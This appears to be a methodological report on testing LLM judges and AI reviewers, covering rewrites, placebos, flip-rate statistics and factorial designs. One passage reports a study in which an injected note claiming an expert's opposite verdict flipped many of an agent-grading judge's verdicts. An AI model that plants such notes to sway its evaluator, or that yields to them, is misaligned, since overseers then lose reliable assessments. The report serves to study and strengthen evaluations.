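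The second assumption fails if, say, a judge penalises typos in correct answers but gives every wrong answer the same low score. Some properties also don't apply to every text. When Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o reverse the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then reverse it back, the final question was about clothes that were "annoyingly the same size".

The same idea can improve a forced tie. A tester who has a model correct the physics in answer B should compare the corrected version with one that the model has corrected and then made wrong again, rather than with the original B. Reber and colleagues note that their results extend to judges that compare two answers. Correctness is harder to reverse than sentiment, though, because an answer can be wrong in many ways. The model should restore the original error, because a different one may be more or less serious.

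### What later work has added

Some later work tries to improve the rewrites. *RewardExplainer* proposes an evidence-guided method that nearly closed the gap in ratings between adding a property (9.60) and removing one (9.32). Feldman and colleagues use features inside a language model to steer it towards texts that vary in the intended way, then adjust statistically for the other information in those texts.

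Shin and Sala use imperfect rewrites in a new way, to combine the scores of a panel of judges. They edit features that shouldn't matter, such as formatting, and record how the judges' scores move together. They then give less weight to patterns of scores that respond to those edits. This reduced the average error on scoring tasks by up to 26.8% compared with existing ways of combining judges.

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), Srivastava, Singh and colleagues train reward models on answers that a language model has made better or worse on one quality. They acknowledge that other features may change too, such as length when the edit targets clarity. To stop the reward model from learning those features, they also show it the same two answers under an unrelated question and label the pair a tie.

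A tester could use this method to check a judge's reasons. If the judge prefers the corrected answer about boiling water even when the question is about French grammar, it can't be because that answer is a correct response to the question. The check is imperfect because a judge may still prefer a true statement to a false one when both are irrelevant.

### Rewriting papers to sound more or less certain

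Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance?*, also compared rewrites with other rewrites. They took 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, half accepted and half rejected, and had Claude Opus 5 write four versions of each. Two versions differed in how certain they sounded. The more confident one had fewer hedges, such as "may" and "suggests", and more boosters, such as "clearly" and "demonstrates". The other two imitated features of native and non-native English, both without grammatical errors. Six models then reviewed each version separately and rated it from 1 to 10.

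Before running the reviewers, the researchers checked that the edits had worked. The confident versions had 0.8 hedges and 3.2 boosters per 1,000 words, and the low-confidence versions had 13.6 and 0.7. The original papers had 1.5 and 1.9, so the low-confidence versions were much further from normal writing than the confident ones. Passage-by-passage similarity to the original was at least 0.997 out of 1. A separate factual consistency score was 0.965 for the confident versions and 0.895 for the low-confidence ones. The low-confidence score rose to 0.935 after the researchers removed hedges and boosters, which suggests that part of the apparent loss came from the hedges.

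All six reviewers favoured the confident versions:

| Reviewer | Higher score for confident / low-confidence version (% of papers) | Mean score: confident / low-confidence / original | Accepted only if confident / only if low-confidence (% of papers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20 / 8 | 3.62 / 3.48 / 3.55 | 5.6 / 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 / 6 | 4.58 / 4.17 / 4.68 | 21.0 / 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36 / 27 | 4.74 / 4.52 / 5.29 | 15.1 / 10.1 |
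| Gemma 3 | 52 / 9 | 7.24 / 6.73 / 7.12 | 0.2 / 0.0 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36 / 10 | 8.02 / 7.71 / 8.02 | 0.2 / 0.0 |
| GLM 4.7 | 55 / 19 | 6.12 / 5.34 / 6.28 | 19.6 / 7.9 |

The average effect was modest, from 0.14 to 0.78 points, but many papers scored close to the acceptance threshold, which the researchers set at 4.5. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 VL gave clearly higher scores to confident writing, but their decisions almost never changed because they scored nearly everything well above the threshold.

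The measured effect of low confidence depends on which texts a tester compares. Gemini scored the low-confidence versions 0.77 points below the original papers, but only 0.22 points below the confident versions. Comparing the low-confidence versions only with the originals would have made the effect look more than three times as large. Something else about the rewriting seems to have lowered the scores, possibly an instruction to delete all references to appendices, which might have made the papers look less complete.

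To separate the effects of hedges and boosters, the researchers edited only those words in the existing rewrites and had three of the models review the results. Adding hedges to the confident versions raised their frequency from 0.7 to 7.0 per 1,000 words and barely changed the number of boosters, and all three models gave lower scores. When the researchers removed boosters, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave lower scores. Adding boosters to the low-confidence versions also lowered scores, perhaps because prose that is both hesitant and emphatic reads oddly. The main result is therefore better described as a penalty for heavy hedging than a reward for confidence.

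No reviewer showed a significant overall preference between native and non-native English. The rewrites might have been too subtle, so the researchers ran 126 papers again and told the reviewers to give substantial weight to linguistic style. Four of the six then significantly favoured the native-style versions, which shows that the edits were strong enough to reveal a preference in those four. Under the ordinary instructions, four of the six gave the native-style versions higher marks for clarity, but not significantly higher overall ratings.

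Confident wording, by contrast, raised all six reviewers' marks for soundness, significance and evidence. Macharla Vasu and colleagues conclude that the reviewers rewarded rhetoric independently of scientific content. This assumes that hedges are separate from content, but sometimes they are part of it. "The method may improve accuracy" is a weaker claim than "the method improves accuracy", and a reviewer could reasonably ask why the authors doubt their own result. The rewriting instructions required the model to preserve the strength of each claim, but the hedged versions had nine times as many hedges as the original papers, so some claims very likely became weaker.

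### Damaging the substance instead

A reviewer that responds to style when the content stays the same may not respond when the content gets worse. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) tested this on 133 accepted papers. A language model mapped how each paper's results supported its conclusions, then broke one of those links. It could turn a correlation into a causal claim, add a conclusion that no experiment supported, or shrink a result until it no longer justified the conclusion. In one paper, it changed a consistency score from 0.907 to 0.807.

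As a comparison, the researchers made edits that left the reasoning intact, such as switching between American and British spelling or moving figure captions. They then tested whether the damaging edits changed each automatic reviewer's score, share of positive comments and number of comments about soundness more than the neutral edits did. None of the reviewers showed a significant difference on any measure.

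A null result like this could mean the measurements were too crude to detect an effect. To rule that out, Dycke and Gurevych simulated a reviewer that always mentioned the flaw and lowered its score. Measured in standard deviations of the effect of neutral edits, the simulated reviewer's average response was 1.70, compared with 0.13 for the most sensitive real reviewer.

The edits could also have failed. Three researchers experienced in the field checked a sample and judged that about 90% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness and 79% changed no more than necessary. They agreed only weakly about the damage, with a chance-corrected score of 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement. But if one edit in ten had missed its target, a real effect would have shrunk by only about a tenth.

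Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review*, damaged 508 accepted papers in three ways. GPT-4o's overall rating on a 10-point scale fell by 0.04 points when they exaggerated the contribution, 0.07 when they removed key details of the method, and 0.04 when they added typos and disorganised text.

Removing details of the method left the soundness score unchanged but lowered the presentation score by a statistically significant amount. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the model wrongly scored missing substance as poor presentation. But the average drop rounds to 0.00, so any real effect was tiny.

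GPT-4o also acted as a meta-reviewer, which reads the paper, its reviews and the authors' reply before giving an overall score. Damaging the paper raised this score by 0.06 to 0.48 points, depending on the prompt and the type of damage. GPT-4o had also written the edits, so the scores may have risen because it rates its own prose higher. Scoring papers that GPT-4o had reworded without damaging them would test that explanation.

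The damage studies used older models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and the confidence study used newer ones, so these results together don't establish that style affects AI reviewers more than substance does. To compare the two effects properly, a tester would have to run both kinds of edit on the same papers with the same reviewers.

The two kinds of edit are also hard to separate. Dycke and Gurevych counted removing a condition from a claim as damage to soundness, while Macharla Vasu and colleagues asked for less qualification as a change of style, provided that the meaning stayed the same. A person has to check whether a particular edit changes the meaning.

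### Checking the edit before running the judge

A manipulation check tests whether an edit changed the intended property and no other. Five checks cover most of what can go wrong:

1. Get blind ratings on every criterion. Raters should score each version without knowing which one is the edit, and should score the criteria that were meant to stay the same as well as the target. Use at least two raters, and ask the judge for its own ratings in separate requests.
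2. Compare the facts one by one. List every claim in each version and mark it as kept, changed, added or lost. Only the claims that the edit targets should change.
3. Match the lengths. Set a limit on the difference in words, and check other visible features, such as headings and lists, at the same time.
4. Make a placebo. This is a rewrite that changes about as many words as the real edit but leaves every criterion alone.
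5. Write down the rules for rejecting a pair before running the judge, and report how many pairs each rule removed.

Automatic similarity scores can't replace comparing the facts in the two versions. In the confidence study, the low-confidence versions scored 0.998 for similarity despite all the added hedges. Changing a figure from 0.907 to 0.807 in a long paper would probably have almost no effect on such a score.

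The placebo matters because models often respond to edits that shouldn't affect them. When Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, the model changed its answer in 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a sentence changed 14.1%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, so the 14.9% alone isn't evidence of gender bias. When they repeated an earlier analysis of how patients' gender and writing style affect medical decisions, using paraphrases as a baseline, only 5 of 120 tests found a significant effect. The same approach can still detect gender bias, as it did when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

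To make a placebo comparable to the real edit, Yang and colleagues measure the share of tokens (words or parts of words) that the real edit changes. They then ask a model for a paraphrase that changes the same share, to within half a percentage point. If 50 attempts all fail, they use the closest paraphrase that doesn't exceed the real edit's share.

When an edit deletes something, the placebo edit should delete something too. *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026), which studies systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, replaces the correct answer in a document with a blank marker. Its placebo replaces a different piece of text with the same marker. Subtracting the placebo's effect from the effect of removing the answer cancels any disturbance from the marker itself.

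Testers need to set the rejection rules before they see the verdicts, because almost every edit has some flaw that could justify dropping it. Otherwise, they may look harder for flaws in the pairs that gave an unwelcome result. Rejecting pairs can also change what the results apply to. If clarity edits usually fail on long answers, the remaining pairs will mostly contain short ones, and the result may not hold for long answers.

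### One pair through the checks

In the earlier boiling-water pair, only B cites a source. The original B reads, "No, the boiling point, being a thing that belongs to the water, is one which stays, wherever one may put the pot, at 100 °C, as the table in a laboratory handbook gives it."

The tester wants to tie the answers on correctness and sets the rules first. Both answers must be equally correct, B's clarity may move by no more than half a point out of 5, B must gain or lose no claims, and its length may change by no more than 10%. A model then produces this first draft:

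"Yes, the boiling point falls as you go up because the air presses less on the water. It is about 90 °C at 3,000 metres, according to a table in a laboratory handbook."

The physics is now right and the length is almost the same, but the draft is much easier to read. It also has five claims where the original had four, because it adds a height. If the judge switched to this version, the tester couldn't tell whether B won on evidence, as intended, or on its new clarity and detail. The tester rejects it and asks for an edit that keeps the original sentence structure:

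"Yes, the boiling point depends on air pressure, so it falls below 100 °C at higher altitudes, as the table in a laboratory handbook shows."

With invented clarity ratings, the checks look like this:

| Check | Original B | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness compared with A | Worse | Equal | Equal |
| Clarity out of 5 | 1.5 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Claims | Answer, reason, temperature, source | Adds a height | Same four |
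| Length in words | 34 | 33 | 35 |
| Outcome | – | Reject | Keep |

The original cites a table that holds only at sea level, so the table doesn't support a claim about mountains. After the correction, a rater may assume that the table covers high altitudes and give B a higher mark for evidence. The edit doesn't affect that criterion if the rubric only requires an answer to cite a source. But if the source must support the claim, the edit affects two criteria, and the tester needs a different pair or a citation that fits both versions equally well.

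Suppose the rubric asks only for a source. The second draft changes six of B's words and adds one, so the placebo should change about seven words while leaving the answer wrong:

"No, the boiling point is a property of the water, so it stays at 100 °C wherever you put the pan, according to the table in a laboratory handbook."

The tester now has the judge compare A with the second draft and with the placebo, each in both orders. If A beats the placebo every time but loses to the second draft every time, correcting the physics changed the verdict, and B's citation then outweighed A's clarity. If A also loses to the placebo, rewording alone changed the verdict, and the tester can't tell from this pair which criterion decided it.

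## Measuring flip rates and catching what single ablations miss

A flip in one pair may not recur in the next, so a tester needs many pairs and a rule for counting flips. Different rules can give very different flip rates for the same verdicts.

### Three ways to count the same flips

Suppose a tester adds the label "reviewed by an editor" to answer B in 200 pairs. The judge must pick a winner, and it sees each pair once without the label and once with it. These counts are invented:

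| | A wins with the label | B wins with the label |
|---|---|---|
| A won without it | 90 | 30 |
| B won without it | 10 | 70 |

The gross flip rate is the share of pairs whose verdict changed, here (30 + 10)/200 = 20%. The net directional shift is the change in one answer's share of wins. B went from 80 wins to 100, so the shift is (30 − 10)/200 = 10 percentage points.

A net shift can be zero even when many verdicts change. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) swaps gender labels between two answers and records how much the first answer's win rate changes. If 20 verdicts moved toward the answer labelled male and 20 moved away from it, this measure would be zero despite 40 flips.

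The third measure is the flip rate among initially correct verdicts, which requires reference labels. Suppose 150 of the 200 original verdicts were correct and 24 of those changed. The rate is 24/150 = 16%. The other 16 flips turned a wrong verdict into a right one, so accuracy fell only from 75% to 71%.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge's accuracy can barely change even when many of its verdicts flip. The judges used tools to check whether an AI agent had completed a task. The researchers then added a note claiming that an expert had reached the opposite verdict. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the note overturned 78 of 731 correct verdicts and 81 of 247 wrong ones. About 16% of all verdicts changed, yet accuracy only went from 74.7% to 75.1%. With Claude Opus 4.7, the note overturned 287 correct verdicts and 150 wrong ones, and accuracy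 fell from 76.3% to 62.3%.

Counting flips among initially correct verdicts works for cues that shouldn't matter, such as a label or a false note. It works less well for forced ties, because making two answers equally correct can change which one should win.

If the judge can also declare a tie, the table needs three rows and three columns. A move from A to a tie counts as a full change in the gross rate, but as a loss of only half a win for A in the net shift.

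### Testing whether the shift is larger than chance

If the editor's label had no effect, a verdict would be as likely to change from A to B as from B to A, so the 40 changed verdicts should split about evenly, like 40 tosses of a fair coin. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would then have a probability of about 0.002. This is McNemar's test, which ignores the 160 pairs whose verdicts stayed the same because they carry no information about direction.

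The tester should also report how precise the shift is. With b changes toward B, c changes away from it and n pairs, the standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(40 − 400/200) / 200 ≈ 0.031,

which gives a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 16 points.

McNemar's test can't compare verdicts before and after an edit if the tester selected the pairs for their original verdict. The forced-tie procedure keeps only pairs with a stable winner and often ties a criterion on which that winner leads. If A won every original pair, verdicts can only move away from A, even when the cause is noise. The tester can instead run a control on the same pairs and compare the two sets of changes. Suppose that, of 100 such pairs, 30 flip only after the real edit, 3 flip only after the control, and 5 flip after both. The coin-toss calculation then applies to the 30 and the 3.

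Both calculations also treat every pair as independent. If the 200 pairs came from 40 questions with five versions each, they might not be, because a question on which the judge wavers could produce five flips at once. With five pairs per question and a correlation of ρ between pairs from the same question, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (5 − 1)ρ.

At ρ = 0.5 the factor is 3, so the interval becomes about 1.7 times as wide and runs from just below zero to about 20 points. The same counts now provide little evidence of an effect.

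The cluster bootstrap is a common way to handle this. The tester draws 40 questions at random with replacement, keeps all five pairs from each, recalculates the shift, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) resample whole tasks this way and never count the two orders of a pair as separate evidence.

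Testing many criteria also makes false alarms more likely. If a judge ignores 12 cues and the tester checks each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%, assuming independent tests. Holm's correction keeps this chance to at most 5%. With five criteria, the tester sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. Suppose the p-values are 0.002, 0.011, 0.030, 0.20 and 0.60. The first two are below their thresholds of 0.01 and 0.0125. The third is above its threshold of 0.0167, so it doesn't count as significant even though it is below 0.05.

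### Finding the noise floor

Significance tests don't identify what caused a change. Four controls help to separate the possible causes:

| Control | What can produce a change or a preference |
|---|---|
| Send the same request again | Random variation between calls |
| Swap the order of the answers | Position and random variation |
| Show two identical answers | Position and random variation, but no difference in content |
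| Make a neutral edit, such as a placebo rewrite | Sensitivity to any rewording, and random variation |

For an edited answer, the most relevant noise floor is usually the flip rate after a neutral edit, because repeating an identical request can give a floor that is much too low. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* tested judges with 48 wordings of the prompt, calling the judge several times with each. Lowering the temperature of Qwen3.6-27B from 1 to 0 reduced the chance that two identical calls disagreed from 35% to under 1%, but the measured dependence on the prompt's wording rose from 0.011 to 0.054. The study changed the prompts rather than the answers, so a tester would still have to measure the effect of neutral edits to answers directly.

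Too few repeats can cause the opposite error, because random variation looks like a response to wording. As a check, the same researchers gave a judge identical prompts under different labels. With two calls per prompt, the usual estimate of dependence on wording was 0.041, although the wording was identical. The estimate dropped to about zero when they used agreement between separate calls to remove the random variation.

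In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two older models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compared the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times. Their mean flip rates were 13.3% and 13.9% at temperature 1, and 2.8% and 7.9% at temperature 0. Both answers in each pair were good, which made the test harder than most.

That study defines the flip rate differently from this report, as the share of repeated verdicts that differ from the most common one. The paper treats this as the chance that a verdict would change on a rerun, but two calls disagree more often than that. A judge that picks A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time has a flip rate of 20%, while two of its calls disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. The paper's averages imply a disagreement rate between about 14% and 24% at temperature 1. The researchers also randomised the order of the answers, so these rates include the effect of position.

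The choice of hosting company can affect the noise floor. In *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026), a judge decided whether evidence supported a claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. Two services ran the same open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, with the same prompts, and their verdicts agreed on only 217 of 279 claims. Among claims that the benchmark labelled as conflicting, 28 verdicts took a side on one service but were "conflicting" on the other, and 5 showed the opposite change. A tester who ran the original answers on one service and the edited answers on the other could mistake the difference between services for a strong effect of the edit. Running both versions on one service, in mixed order, avoids this.

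### Correcting a flip rate for noise

Noise creates some flips and hides others, so subtracting the noise floor from the observed flip rate isn't quite right. Let f be the observed flip rate and r the rate at which two calls on the same version disagree. Let t be the true flip rate, the share of pairs whose verdict would change if the judge had no random variation. Assume there are two possible verdicts, errors in different calls are independent, and the error rate is the same for every pair and both verdicts.

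If the edit leaves the true verdict alone, the calls before and after it disagree with probability r. If the edit changes the true verdict, the two calls disagree unless exactly one of them is an error. Exactly one error is also what makes two repeats disagree, so it has probability r, and the observed flip has probability 1 − r. Putting the two cases together,

f = (1 − t)·r + t·(1 − r) = r + t·(1 − 2r),

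and therefore

t = (f − r) / (1 − 2r).

With f = 0.30 and r = 0.10, the true rate is 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. Subtracting r from f would give 0.20, because it leaves out the real flips that noise hid.

The same noise shrinks the measured net shift. It pulls each answer's share of wins toward 50%, which multiplies the shift by √(1 − 2r), or 0.89 in this example. A true shift of 10 points would appear as about 9.

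The correction requires f and r to come from the same kind of verdict. If each verdict is a majority of three calls, r must be the rate at which two such majorities disagree, so the published rates from *The Coin Flip Judge?* would be the wrong ones to use. A tester can also replace r with the flip rate after a neutral edit, if the edit's effects are roughly as random as the formula assumes. If neutral edits flipped 20% of verdicts, the estimate would fall to 0.10/0.60, or about 17%.

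The least realistic assumption is that noise is equal across pairs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the two judges had median flip rates of 4% and 6%, but each exceeded 20% on 8 of the 29 questions. Real flips are also likely to cluster in close pairs, where the judge is least consistent.

Suppose half the pairs have no noise and the other half have r = 0.20. Real flips occur only in the noisy half, in 50% of its pairs, so the true flip rate across all pairs is 25%. The observed rate is also 25%, because as many real flips are hidden by noise as false ones are created. Using the average r of 0.10, the formula gives 0.15/0.80, or about 19%. Applying it to each half separately and averaging the results gives the correct 25%, so testers should measure r for different groups of pairs if they can.

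Majority voting reduces noise but doesn't eliminate it. Brown and colleagues took the majority of three verdicts with and without the expert's note. If a judge is right on 70% of calls for a particular task, a majority of three will be right 78% of the time. Even without a note, 22% of correct majorities on such tasks would become wrong on a rerun. But this noise can't explain the main result, because under the same voting procedure the confident expert's note flipped 26% of correct verdicts, while a hedged remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work flipped 8%.

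### What identical answers can reveal

Usami and colleagues call a preference between two identical answers "dark current", after the signal a light sensor produces in darkness. In their main test, two Qwen models judged 102 duplicated answers from the RewardBench 2 benchmark, each under neutral and strict instructions. Both models called every pair a tie under both sets of instructions.

Zero errors in 102 trials does not rule out a low error rate. A judge that picked a winner 2.9% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors. When gpt-oss-120b later judged the same duplicates under neutral instructions, it picked a winner twice. The observed rate was 2%, but the upper bound was 6%, so the result could not rule out a true rate above the 5% limit set in advance.

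Blank answers need their own row in the results. Llama-3.1-8B called a tie for all 40 pairs of identical ordinary answers, but picked a winner for all 40 pairs of empty answers and all 40 pairs containing only spaces. Pooling the three sets gives an error rate of 67%, when the actual rates are 0% for ordinary answers and 100% for both kinds of blank answer.

A judge that always answered "tie" would pass every test with duplicates, so a tester also needs pairs with a known difference. Qwen2.5-32B made no errors on duplicates under either neutral or strict instructions. When one answer was better according to the benchmark, it picked that answer 82% of the time under neutral instructions and 59% under strict ones. The strict instructions raised the number of ties from 1 to 67 in 204 comparisons.

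Duplicates are also an easy test. Usami and colleagues wrote 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same checklist items. Llama-3.1-8B had called every ordinary duplicate a tie, but it picked a winner in all 60 of these pairs. It chose the same position in both orders in 58 pairs and the same answer in two. Qwen2.5-14B chose the same position in 32 pairs and the same answer in 27. Some of those 27 choices may reflect real differences outside the checklist, but position is the more likely cause of Llama's 58.

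Equal quality is easier to establish for code. The researchers made 96 pairs of programs that were written differently but gave the same output for every permitted input, which they confirmed by running them all. Three newer judges called every pair a tie, whichever program came first. The judges had instructions to ignore style, length and efficiency, so a judge with a broader rubric might do worse.

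### Seeing movement that a verdict hides

A binary verdict changes only when an edit removes the winner's whole margin. Suppose an edit lowers the log-odds that a judge picks A from 3 to 0.5. The probability of A falls from 95% to 62%, but one call before the edit and one after will probably both return A. The tester would then record no flip, even though the edit removed most of A's advantage.

Running each version 20 times and comparing the shares of A wins would show much of this movement. The estimate would still be rough, because a share near 50% has a standard error of about 11 points with 20 calls. Scoring on a scale also helps if the judge uses enough of the range.

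For this reason, Brown and colleagues switched to a graded output when testing which properties of the note mattered. They showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 an agent's failed attempt at a task and a list of seven or nine error types, and asked it to mark each one present or absent. The note now said that all the listed errors were present. The effect was the number of extra errors marked, divided by the number the judge had left unmarked without the note. If a judge marked two of seven errors without the note and five with it, the effect would be 3/5 = 60%.

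They changed one property of the note at a time:

| Property | Effect of each wording |
|---|---|
| Claimed source | Domain expert 80%, reviewer 69%, no source 62%, automated checker 54%, another LLM judge 38% |
| Confidence | "Definitely" 62%, "likely" 41%, "appearing to" 35%, "possibly" 22% |
| Purpose | States that the errors are present 65% or 46%, asks the judge to check for them 22% or 24% |

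Each part of the last row gives two figures, one for a statement and one for a command. Whether the note made a claim mattered much more than its grammar. A pass-or-fail verdict could easily have missed the difference between, say, "likely" and "appearing to".

The graded output also has drawbacks. Marking types of error is a different task from deciding whether the agent succeeded, so a large effect on the marks may not flip the verdict. The percentage also depends on how many errors the judge initially left unmarked. If it left only one, the percentage can only be 0% or 100%.

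Another option is to use the probability that a model assigns to each verdict. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, convert these probabilities to log-odds and split them into effects of the item, the judge and the change in conditions. One term measures how far a change moves all the judges on a panel, and another measures how far it moves a particular judge beyond that. In principle, this detects movement even when every verdict stays the same.

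Xu found that the method fails when a judge writes its reasoning before the verdict. In 279 responses from gpt-oss-120b, the median probability of the stated verdict was 1.000 and the lowest was 0.99998. The judge took a side on 57 claims that the benchmark labelled as conflicting, and "conflicting" was never among the 20 most likely next tokens. The judge had already stated its conclusion in the reasoning, and the final word only copied it.

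Asking for the verdict before the reasoning might spread the probabilities out, but it could also change the verdicts. Repeating the whole response avoids this problem because the reasoning can vary each time. This takes more calls, but it measures the judge that people will use.

### Where single ablations fail

One-at-a-time ablation removes each cue while leaving the others in place, so it can miss a cue completely if another is enough to produce the same verdict.

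Take a pair of correct answers in which B is clearer and cites a source, while A gives more detail. The judge picks B. The tester makes B as unclear as A, then restores it and removes the citation, and finally makes both changes at once. Here are the winners for three possible judges:

| B's remaining advantages | Either advantage is enough | Both are needed | Only the citation matters |
|---|---|---|---|
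| Clarity and citation | B | B | B |
| Citation only | B | A | B |
| Clarity only | B | A | A |
| Neither | A | A | A |

For the judge that needs only one advantage, removing either clarity or citations alone never changes the verdict, but removing both flips every pair. A tester who ran only single ablations would wrongly conclude that neither cue has an effect. For the judge that needs both advantages, each single ablation flips every pair, and the two flip rates add up to 200%, so neither rate can be that cue's separate share of the cause.

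The four rows form a two-by-two design. Let Y be 1 if B wins and 0 if A wins, with one subscript for clarity and one for the citation, each 1 if the advantage is present. The interaction is

I = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀.

It is −1 if either advantage is enough, +1 if both are needed, and 0 if only the citation matters.

The tester should calculate the interaction, I, for each pair before averaging. If either advantage is enough in half the pairs and both are needed in the other half, each single ablation flips 50% of the pairs and the average interaction is zero. A judge that relies only on clarity in half the pairs and only on the citation in the rest would produce the same averages. The tester can tell these judges apart from the results for individual pairs, if the calls are repeated enough to average out the noise.

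Even a judge that simply adds up points can produce an interaction in its verdicts. Suppose it gives B 3 points for clarity and 3 for the citation. If A's extra detail is worth 2 points, B wins by 4 and would still win by 1 after losing either advantage. If the detail is worth 5, B wins by only 1, and losing either advantage reverses the verdict. The same judge therefore appears in different columns of the table depending on how close the pair is. A graded score would reveal the simple rule, because B's lead would fall by 3 after each single ablation and by 6 after both.

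### The general objection to changing one thing at a time

Engineers and scientists have the same problem when they test which inputs drive a mathematical model. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) gives a geometric proof that changing one input at a time is inefficient.

If every input is scaled from 0 to 1, the possible combinations fill a cube. A one-at-a-time test starts at the centre and moves along straight lines toward the faces, so every point it visits lies inside the largest ball that fits in the cube. With two inputs, that ball is a circle covering 79% of a square. With three inputs it fills 52% of the cube, and with ten it fills only 0.25%. Saltelli's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (UABDivulga, 2016) puts the unexplored share for ten inputs at 99.75%, and adds that the one-at-a-time method works only if the model is linear.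 For example, a chemical mixture might explode only at a particular combination of conditions that the test would never reach.

The geometry doesn't apply directly to cues that are either present or absent, but one-at-a-time tests cover few of their combinations too. With ten such cues, a test covers 11 of 1,024 combinations, or about 1%. This low coverage is harmless if the cues' effects add up, because the tester can then predict the other 99%. Freedman and Toni found little sign of interactions when models chose between options in tables. But even an additive judge has to turn its total into a verdict, and that step alone can hide a cue's effect, as the point-counting example shows.

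*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) illustrates a weaker form of the problem. It varied elements of a judge's design, such as the model, prompt and rating scale, and measured how much the bias of the judge's toxicity ratings changed. Changing one element moved the bias by 0.15 to 0.19 points on average, while two arbitrary designs differed by 0.22, so single changes explain only part of the difference between designs. This doesn't show that the elements interact, because their separate effects could add up to the larger difference.

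### Full factorial designs and Shapley values

A full factorial design tests every combination. With k cues that are each present or absent, it needs 2ᵏ versions of each pair, compared with k + 1 for one-at-a-time ablation. Suppose a tester has 100 pairs and runs each version three times in both orders, which makes 600 calls per version:

| Cues | One at a time | Every combination |
|---|---|---|
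| 2 | 1,800 calls | 2,400 calls |
| 3 | 2,400 calls | 4,800 calls |
| 5 | 3,600 calls | 19,200 calls |
| 10 | 6,600 calls | 614,400 calls |

Preparing the texts may take more work than running the calls, since each version needs its own checks. Covering every combination of five cues for 100 pairs would require 3,200 versions, and some combinations may be impossible to write naturally.

For two or three cues, though, the full design is usually worth running. It detects interactions and uses every call to estimate the average effect of every cue. With three cues and 800 calls, each estimate compares 400 calls with the cue to 400 without it. A one-at-a-time test divides the same calls among four versions, so each comparison has only 200 calls on each side.

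The design can also include test conditions as variables. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (2012) recommends including the scenario as a variable in a single analysis instead of repeating the analysis for each scenario. A tester could do the same with the order of the answers or the layout of the prompt, to learn whether a citation matters only when the cited answer comes first.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, condense a factorial design into one number per cue. Imagine starting with every cue removed and adding them back in a random order. A cue's Shapley value is the average change in the outcome when it is added, taken over all possible orders. With two cues and v standing for the outcome, the value of the first is

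φ₁ = ½·[v(1) − v(neither)] + ½·[v(both) − v(2)].

The values always add up to the difference between the outcome with all the cues and the outcome with none.

In the boiling-water pair from earlier, the weighted sum favours A by 6 for correctness and 3 for clarity, and B by 2 each for evidence and specificity. Tying one criterion at a time changes the verdict only when that criterion is correctness. If a win for A counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, the Shapley values are 0.63 for correctness, 0.29 for clarity, and −0.21 each for evidence and specificity. They sum to 0.5, the difference between A's win and the draw that would result if everything were tied. Clarity gets credit, even though tying it alone doesn't change the verdict, because it would decide the verdict in some other combinations, such as when correctness and specificity are both tied.

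Shapley values can't distinguish the two cases where single ablation fails. Each of B's two advantages gets a value of ½ whether one alone is enough for B to win or both are needed. To show which case applies, the tester has to report the interaction too, or the results for all four versions. The Shapley average also gives weight to combinations that may almost never occur in practice, such as two answers that match on every criterion but one.

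With many cues, a tester can estimate Shapley values from a random sample of orders. It may be more useful to start by removing all the suspected cues together, which shows whether the group matters at all. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) recommends methods that can handle groups and capture interactions.

The tester can next remove each cue from the full version and add each cue alone to the version with none. This takes 2k + 2 versions for k cues, so five cues need 12 versions instead of the 32 needed to test every combination. If no single removal changes the verdict but several single additions restore it, the cues are redundant. If every removal changes it and no addition restores it, the judge needs all the cues together. If no single removal or addition changes the verdict but removing the whole group does, the judge may need some smaller combination,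 such as any two cues out of three, which testing pairs can check.

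## Checking the result against criterion scores, rubric changes and explanations

The edits used to force a tie may change more than the tester intended, so it helps to compare the result with evidence that doesn't depend on them. The tester can look at the judge's score on each criterion, change the rubric but not the answers, or read the judge's explanations.

### Rebuilding the verdict from criterion scores

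Many judges score each criterion as well as the whole answer. A tester can regress the overall score on the criterion scores, which means finding the weights that best reproduce it:

o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + … + β_k·f_k + ε.

Here o is the overall score, each f is a criterion score, each β is a fitted weight, and ε is the error left over. The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in overall scores that the formula reproduces.

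Feuer and colleagues call this share "schematic adherence". They also fit a version with squares and products of the scores, which allows for curved relationships and interactions, and use the higher of the two R² values. They tested four judges on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. In a single response, each judge compared two answers on five criteria, considered how much each criterion should count for that kind of question, and gave an overall verdict.

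| Judge | Variation in overall verdicts left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning on | 51.9% |
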